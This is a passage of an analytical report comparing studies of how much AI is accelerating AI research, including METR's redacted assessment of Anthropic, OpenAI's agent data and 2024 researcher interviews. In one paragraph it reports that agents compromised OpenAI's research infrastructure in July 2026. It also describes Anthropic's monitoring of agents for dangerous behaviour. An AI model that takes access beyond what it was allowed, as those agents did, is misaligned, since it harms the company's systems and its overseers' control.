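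Whether the acceleration will continue depends on what limits research next. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would clearly prevent further acceleration. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself.) This is hard to reconcile with the views of Forethought's interviewees, most of whom expected the time experiments take to run to become the main constraint. However, they were imagining 900 times as much labour, and a company whose research has only doubled in speed may not have reached that limit yet.

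### What outsiders can check

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication, and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The cuts included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which would have been the most useful evidence about individual research tasks. METR could still state its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

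METR received free use of Anthropic's models for the work but no other payment. It disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticized redactions.

The private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave more detail about the speed-up from AI than the public version, which described it as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

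The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks the company has already met it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, but agreed that catastrophic risks from them were low.

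A company has reasons both to overstate and to understate its progress. Fast progress impresses investors, but an official doubling triggers the company's own safety policy and attracts regulators. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several organizations work inside the company and monitor figures such as the automation index. Outside raters could then rate a sample of the 542 categories themselves, and comparing their ratings with Claude's would show whether Claude's are systematically too high.

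Even with outside access, Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 3.1 agent workdays would not be comparable. They measure different things, and converting one into the other would require data on how much human time each task takes. The companies' figures would be comparable if both rated the same categories in the same way and with the same weights.

Company data is the only direct evidence of how leading AI companies use their unreleased models. It covers long projects in huge codebases, which a benchmark can hardly reproduce. It lacks a comparison with similar researchers who do the same work without AI. A company could create one by withholding its best model from a random half of its staff for a month, but few companies would accept the delay. Even METR, which pays developers to take part in such experiments, has trouble recruiting people willing to work without AI. It believes it is losing data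 on the most active AI users in particular, whose work AI is most likely to have changed.

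## How the studies compare, and where they disagree

The interviews, task ratings and company records all suggest that coding is easier to automate than choosing a research direction. Because the methods are so different, this agreement probably reflects how AI research works. The studies agree much less about the tasks in between, and about what makes a task easy or hard to automate.

Two studies may disagree about a task because one is wrong about what AI can do, because they use the same name for different work, or because one is two years older than the other. More evidence about AI's abilities would settle only the first kind of disagreement.

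### Checkability

Owen asked researchers whether any of their tasks were particularly suited to automation in the next five years, and why. People tend to answer such a question by describing what they find difficult themselves. One participant, P8, explained that making code faster takes more effort than a quick experiment because it means writing a correct first version, timing it, finding the slow part and trying again. Each round also ends with a measurement that can be used to check the result. Such checks matter most when training an AI system to do a task, but the interview script had no question about training. Participants gave ease of checking as a reason only for debugging.

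Benchmark developers can only include tasks that someone can score. The 0 to 5 scale in Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) has no such requirement. Raters record how much of a task AI does, so two tasks can both get a 3 even if a program can check one in seconds and nobody can check the other. This suits the list's purpose, because Epoch AI wanted to avoid "streetlighting", which means forecasting from whatever is easiest to measure, and limiting the list to checkable tasks would have repeated that mistake.

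Some newer evidence suggests that the researchers of 2024 underrated how much it matters whether an answer can be checked. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of four measures. All three consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can easily verify the answer. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, although it also requires working code. Models get only five attempts at each of its problems and no outside tools. One possible explanation is that companies have not trained their models for these conditions. If so, a reliable check helps most when a model can use it many times. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of older data for WeirdML V2, so it could easily have missed a change.

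The same bias affects the best outside evidence about a company. Lorica points out that much of METR's evidence on Anthropic's acceleration comes from tasks with clear answers, so it is uncertain how well the finding applies to messier work.

### Compute cost

Three of Owen's eight participants thought a shortage of computing power could hold back automation, while most of Forethought's five participants considered it the main constraint. Much of the difference comes from the questions. Owen asked which tasks AI could take over, while Forethought's participants had to assume that it could do them all and say what still held their project back. Forethought's script also listed possible gains "for getting around the compute bottleneck", so its wording already assumed that computing power was a bottleneck.

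Both groups could be right, because AI may be able to write all of a company's experiments even if the company lacks the computing power to run them.

Benchmark developers give every agent the same compute budget. This makes the comparison fair, but it removes a decision researchers make all the time, which is how much computing power to give an experiment. The budget in OpenAI's Kaggle benchmark is also far too small for the retraining run in the sparse attention project. The 0 to 5 scale doesn't account for compute use, so AI could earn a 5 for looking after a training run that still takes three weeks.

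More computing power could also explain the faster progress in the company data. METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, while Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half. If AI makes researchers faster, they have more ideas to test. The company then has a strong incentive to give them more chips as well, and some of the gain comes from those chips.

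Tadepalli uses the same formula as Redwood Research, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and computing power for experiments has 0.45. Suppose that AI makes researchers twice as fast and the company also doubles its chips for experiments:

research speed = 2^0.55 × 2^0.45 = 2

Without the additional chips, research would go 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast, which is less than half of the gain. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but that is only the computing power used to train the models themselves, and Tadepalli's argument is about the computing power used for experiments.

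This dispute is partly about what "cause" means. If managers bought chips because AI had made them more useful, one could credit AI with the whole gain. But a government that wants to know what a limit on research chips would achieve needs to count the chips' contribution separately. Tadepalli concludes that such limits look more attractive when this is done.

### Judgment

Judgment is the usual reason for calling a task hard, but the studies use the idea loosely. Participants in Owen's interviews talked about deep reasoning, novelty and open-ended planning, and judgment is not one of the five obstacles in that study. Many of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed talked about creativity, and two talked about telling good ideas from bad ones. One of Forethought's participants thought AI would have more intuition than existing programs that search automatically for better model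 designs, but that the gain would stay limited until AI matched people at setting priorities and planning research.

Epoch AI dealt with the vagueness by dividing tasks that require taste more finely than other tasks. Benchmark developers mostly avoided it by choosing the problem and the measure of success themselves. For example, an agent in a Kaggle competition has to decide what to try next, but not whether the problem is worth working on.

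When an expert calls a task hard because it takes judgment, the expert may have seen AI do it badly, or there may only be no test for it. For example, no score exists for how well AI chooses research programs. Where researchers have tested a small piece of judgment, people have not always done well. In the study by Wen and colleagues, experts did about as well as chance at predicting which of two research ideas would work.

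### The eight tasks side by side

The table compares the findings for the eight tasks in Owen's study. The 2026 ratings come from the *ZGCM-1* team, who used agents to help build a small language model and rated the agents' role from 1 to 5. Their categories only roughly match Owen's. Epoch AI's own ratings cover more than sixty narrower tasks, and an average for each of Owen's eight tasks would depend on how many narrower tasks Epoch AI had split it into. Anthropic's automation index combines all of the company's research into a single figure, so it doesn't fit in any row. An empty cell means none of the studies measured the task separately.

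| Task | 2024 rating | Later interviews | *ZGCM-1* rating, 2026 | Benchmarks and tests | Company data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-level planning | Harder | Having ideas often expected to be harder than carrying them out | 2, for designing architectures and algorithms | Predicting the better of two ideas | Very small share of agents' output at OpenAI |
| Detailed planning | Unclear | Gain from better-designed experiments: 10% to fivefold | 4, together with monitoring and analysis | Part of most benchmarks, rarely scored separately | AI's next step preferred in 64% of researchers' detours at Anthropic |
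| Prototype engineering | Easier | Most expect AI to master programming first | 3, for creating datasets only | Kaggle competitions, replicating papers | Code was most of agents' output at OpenAI in January |
| Performance engineering | Unclear | One researcher expects a doubling from each of four improvements | 3, for chip routines and training software | Speed tests, including METR's pilot with people | |
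| Debugging | Easier | Gain from bug-free experiments: 5% to fivefold | | Part of most benchmarks, rarely scored separately | Fewer researchers attend help sessions at OpenAI |
| Organizing distributed training | Unclear | Gain from better use of staff and chips: "little" to a hundredfold | 3 | Very few | More technical help from agents at OpenAI |
| Monitoring training runs | Easier | AI could watch constantly and stop experiments early | 4, together with planning and analysis | Small runs only, as part of other tasks | More monitoring by agents at OpenAI |
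| Analyzing results | Harder | Faster with AI, but no separate estimate | 4, together with planning and monitoring | Below the standard for employees in Epoch AI's test | More analysis by agents at OpenAI |

Prototype engineering is the only task for which every column supports the same conclusion. The company data is weaker evidence than it looks, because it mostly shows how much researchers use AI for a task rather than how well the AI does it.

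### Performance engineering

Owen's participants were unsure whether AI could reason well enough to improve working code, but benchmark developers like the task of making code faster because a program can measure speed. The age of the interviews explains most of this difference, since the participants were judging GPT-4 and similar models. In METR's 2026 pilot study, people with a newer model were about 1.8 times as fast as people with an older one. The newer model evidently contributed more to finding improvements, though people still worked alongside it.

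However, Owen's category also includes improving a dataset. The result is measurable, as it is for faster code, but an agent can't use trial and error as freely because testing each version means training a model on it. If each test of faster code takes a minute, an agent can try 60 versions in an hour. At 2,000 processor-hours per test, trying 60 versions of a dataset would take 120,000 processor-hours, or about 21 months on eight chips.

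Participants suggested an agent test in which the AI repeatedly improves a dataset and the testers measure how well a model trained on it performs. P5 complained that neither of the test tasks in the interviews involved datasets, although researchers spend a lot of effort working on datasets. A benchmark score for making code faster is therefore weak evidence of how well AI can do the other tasks in the category.

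One of Forethought's participants estimated a doubling here from each of four sources: doing some of the arithmetic with fewer digits, adjusting the model's architecture, choosing data better and improving the training algorithm. If the four gains were independent, they would combine into a 16-fold gain. But a participant who listed the same four improvements warned that testing them would still take computing power.

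### Debugging

Studies that disagree about debugging are often considering different kinds of bugs. Six of Owen's participants emphasized that bugs vary greatly in difficulty, and three that an error with a message may be easier to fix than wrong behaviour without one. The "easier" rating depends on being able to verify the fix, which is simple when a program that used to crash now runs.

In the sparse attention project, a setting might fail to load without an error message, so the code never limits the model's attention. The test that compares the new code with full attention would pass, because both would be using full attention. The model's scores would look excellent for the same reason, and the team might report that sparse attention does not reduce accuracy. Someone would discover the mistake by noticing that the code was no faster.

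Finding a bug that produces wrong results without crashing depends on inventing the right check. P5 described a model that did not load properly from another team's software. P5 would first run it on a single machine and compare its behaviour with known correct results, then add one complication at a time until the problem came back. P5's comparison made the error checkable, but AI that can only use checks supplied by someone else will be much better at fixing crashes than wrong results.

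The definition also affects the estimates from Forethought's interviews, where the gain from having no bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Some participants pointed out that "bug" could include running an experiment and realizing only when the results come in that the question was confused. One thought that avoiding such subtle mistakes would save a great deal. Under this broad definition, much of debugging is planning. The gain would also depend on the field, since reinforcement learning experiments tend to have more coding errors than others.

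OpenAI reports that attendance fell at several teams' help sessions for troubleshooting experiments, but it does not say whether the problems there were crashes or silently wrong results. Nobody has published a comparison of how well AI finds obvious and silent errors in research code, so it is still unknown whether P8's "infinitely more useful" debugger exists yet.

### Running large experiments

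Monitoring a training run looks like an easy task in almost every column of the table. P1 called it "babysitting training runs", and Anthropic counts overseeing a model's training as engineering. The studies rarely disagree about whether AI can do it, but they leave out how reliable AI would have to be on the largest runs.

Mistakes can waste more computing time as runs get bigger. If nobody notices a failure for two days, a run on eight chips wastes 384 chip-hours, but a run on 10,000 chips wastes 480,000. Long runs also give AI more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an AI system checks a run every hour for 60 days and makes the right decision 99.9% of the time. Its chance of getting through all 1,440 checks without a mistake is 0.999^1440, or about 24%. For a three-day run, the chance would be 93%. The *ZGCM-1* team's score of 4 for monitoring comes from training a small model, so it is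 weak evidence about the large, long runs that would worry a company most.

Testers could build a cheap benchmark by giving an AI the records of past runs and asking it when something went wrong and why. Owen's participants suggested a similar test in which the AI would also propose a fix. But testers couldn't tell from the records whether the fix would have worked, and testing it on a large run is very expensive.

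Agents with access to training systems can also cause problems. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service it used for training, restored it with more restrictions, and stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. These agents may not have been monitoring anything, but an agent that monitors a large run would need similar access to restart it.

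Organizing distributed training has the least evidence of any task in the table. Two of Owen's participants emphasized its importance, but nobody suggested how to test it. The estimates from Forethought's interviews range so widely that they are hard to use. One participant saw little room for improvement because companies already use their chips very efficiently. Another expected large gains, but from fixing problems between people, such as managers who do not pass on information or teams that pursue their own interests. OpenAI's staff report that agents are very good at fixing problems with internal infrastructure, which is part of the task. There is no comparable evidence on how well agents decide which team gets the chips.

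### Analyzing results

Owen's participants put analysis among the hardest tasks, but two years later AI does a good deal of it. One reason for the mismatch is that "analysis" covers several kinds of work, including looking through examples, working out why a system behaves as it does, and deciding whether the results support the hypothesis.

P2's example was searching a model's wrong answers for the behaviour that caused most of them. AI can now sort thousands of answers by type of mistake, and a person can check a sample. In Epoch AI's test on its own work, models were better at clearly defined data analysis than at picking out the key findings.

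Some analysis tasks can be turned into benchmarks. Participants suggested asking an agent to predict a large model's performance from experiments on small ones. Suppose three models have errors of 4.0, 3.6 and 3.24, and each was trained with ten times as much computing power as the one before. The error falls by 10% at each step, so the next model should have an error of about 2.92. If the testers have already trained that model and kept the result secret, a program can score the prediction.

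Interpretation is still hard to test. If the next model's error is 3.1, the researcher has to decide whether the trend has ended, the training run had a fault or the measurement was noisy. Each explanation calls for a different experiment. The 2024 rating is out of date for the routine part of the work, but no later study has shown that it was wrong about interpretation.

The *ZGCM-1* team's 4 does not contradict the "harder" rating, because it also covers planning and monitoring.

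### Three kinds of planning

Planning causes the most confusion because it includes generating ideas, choosing among them and setting research direction, and the evidence is different for each.

AI can generate almost any number of ideas, and researchers who still doubt this may be thinking of older models. The quality of those ideas is less certain. In Epoch AI's test of invention, neither model came up with a new training method that came close to one people had invented.

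The studies disagree factually about how well AI can select ideas and next steps. Wen and colleagues trained a system that did better than expert researchers at predicting which of two ideas would work, but the sample was small. In Anthropic's test of next steps, the newer model beat the researcher's choice more often than the older one did, though only at moments when the researcher had taken a detour. These tests support the view that AI can learn to make small choices with quick results, but they don't show how it compares with good researchers in everyday work.

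There is no test of how well AI sets research direction. Owen's participants suggested asking an agent to improve an important measure in a large project by any means, and the study lists this as a test of high-level planning. The test would show how well AI generates and selects ideas, but not whether it would have chosen a worthwhile goal, because someone has already decided which measure matters. Claude's 76% success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026, which gentic.news reports was up 50 points, doesn't show this either, because a person can set the goal of a task and leave only the method open.

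Detailed planning falls mostly in the first two parts, so its 2024 rating of "unclear" is probably too cautious now. The "harder" rating for high-level planning is more difficult to judge. Companies say people still set the direction, but this may be because AI would do it badly or because managers have not given it the task.

### The 2024 predictions after two years

Owen's participants made predictions for the five years to August 2029, and less than half of that period has passed. A prediction that something will happen can already have come true. Predictions that something won't happen may already have been proved wrong, but they can't be confirmed until the period ends.

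All eight interviewees expected coding and debugging to be automated before planning and analysis, and they were right. Anthropic wrote in its system card for Mythos Preview that the acceleration was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgment.

The two extreme optimists were closer to the truth than the two pessimists. P7 predicted that "humans will just be talking in natural language to this huge model", which would manage the code, run the experiments and perhaps manage the next training run. Much of the first part has happened. OpenAI's agents now carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, though people often still have to step in. Globaia reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, so the prediction about managing a training run is still unproven.

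The four participants in the middle expected better assistants and few fully automated tasks. Read literally, this is the most accurate prediction so far, because none of Anthropic's research had reached level 5 by August 2026. But it doesn't convey how fast the work changed. In the six months to August, the share of work in which AI did most of the task rose from less than 1% to 26%.

The pessimists expected AI to help with easier software engineering and do little for research. P1 thought that research, mathematics and first-rate software engineering depend on finding simple truths in messy data, and doubted that a model trained to predict the next word could learn to do this. But Epoch AI later found that progress had accelerated in programming and mathematics. P1 may still have been partly right about the limits of next-word prediction, since companies now also use reinforcement learning,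 which rewards a model for correct answers.

The four participants who worried about reliability identified a real problem. Review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude writes code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The participants were wrong only if they thought this problem would cancel the gain. They also imagined a person inspecting everything, but in Anthropic's monitoring for dangerous behaviour, AI flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week for a closer look and only about 50 go to a person, IT之家 reports. That system looks for harmful actions, however, so it would not catch an agent's honest mistake in an experiment.

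The prediction about computing power has been less accurate so far. Participants suggested that companies might prefer to use their chips for experiments and larger models instead of agents. But at OpenAI, the median researcher now uses more than $600 worth of AI a day. The company still expects computing power to become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

Other forecasts have been too slow as well. Mowshowitz compares METR's findings with the *AI 2027* scenario, which many people considered extreme, and concludes that the acceleration is several months ahead of the scenario. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about a year and a half before the end of Owen's forecast period. This is a target, so it is weaker evidence than events that have already happened.

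### P1's ceiling

P1 made the study's most precise prediction, that AI that only assists a researcher would bring "at most, in my view, a 20 to 50% improvement", and called even that optimistic. P1 expected a sudden acceleration only if AI replaced researchers' labour.

The evidence from Anthropic is a good test of this because METR attributes most of the speed-up there to AI that helps researchers, not to AI that works alone. METR measured the company's overall progress, while P1 described a person's productivity, so the figures need converting. The table uses Redwood Research's formula to calculate how much faster AI would have to make researchers, given different estimates of the overall speed-up and of AI's share in it. An entry of 1.5× matches the top of P1's range.

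| Overall speed-up in progress | If AI caused 80% of it | If AI caused 50% of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3×, METR's low figure | 1.7× | 1.4× |
| 2×, METR's central estimate | 4.2× | 2.8× |
| 3×, METR's high figure | 9× | 5.3× |

Only one entry is within P1's range. Tadepalli's argument puts AI's share of the increase below 50%, so the right-hand column is roughly the most it allows. But if progress has doubled, P1's ceiling holds only if AI caused less than about 17% of the increase, far below either estimate.

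Both the formula and the figure for AI's share are rough guesses. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed from its public account had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's private estimate in August was just below a doubling, and Brinsa reports that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Staff surveys cannot settle the question either. Anthropic's researchers estimated a fourfold gain, but METR notes that earlier research found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

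One direct measurement falls within P1's range. In METR's repeated trial with open-source developers in 2026, AI made them an estimated 1.2 times as fast, although METR believes the true gain was larger. The developers were not AI researchers at a leading company and did not have access to such a company's unreleased models.

P1's ceiling was therefore probably too low for leading AI companies, though it may have been about right for other programmers as late as early 2026. P1 can also be read as correct about the kind of AI it described, which would "co-pilot a little bit" while a person did the work. When AI does most of a task and the researcher only approves the result, the AI has replaced most of the labour, even if the company still calls it an assistant. P1 treated assistance and replacement as alternatives, but a researcher can now switch between them several times a day.

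A record of how researchers spend their time would help to distinguish AI replacing their labour from AI assisting them. In 2024, Owen proposed collecting one, and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, OpenAI's follow-up of November 2026, includes a section on how its researchers allocate their time. If researchers spend fewer hours on a task while completing more of it, AI is replacing their labour on it. If the hours stay the same and the output rises, AI's role is closer to the assistance that P1 had in mind.
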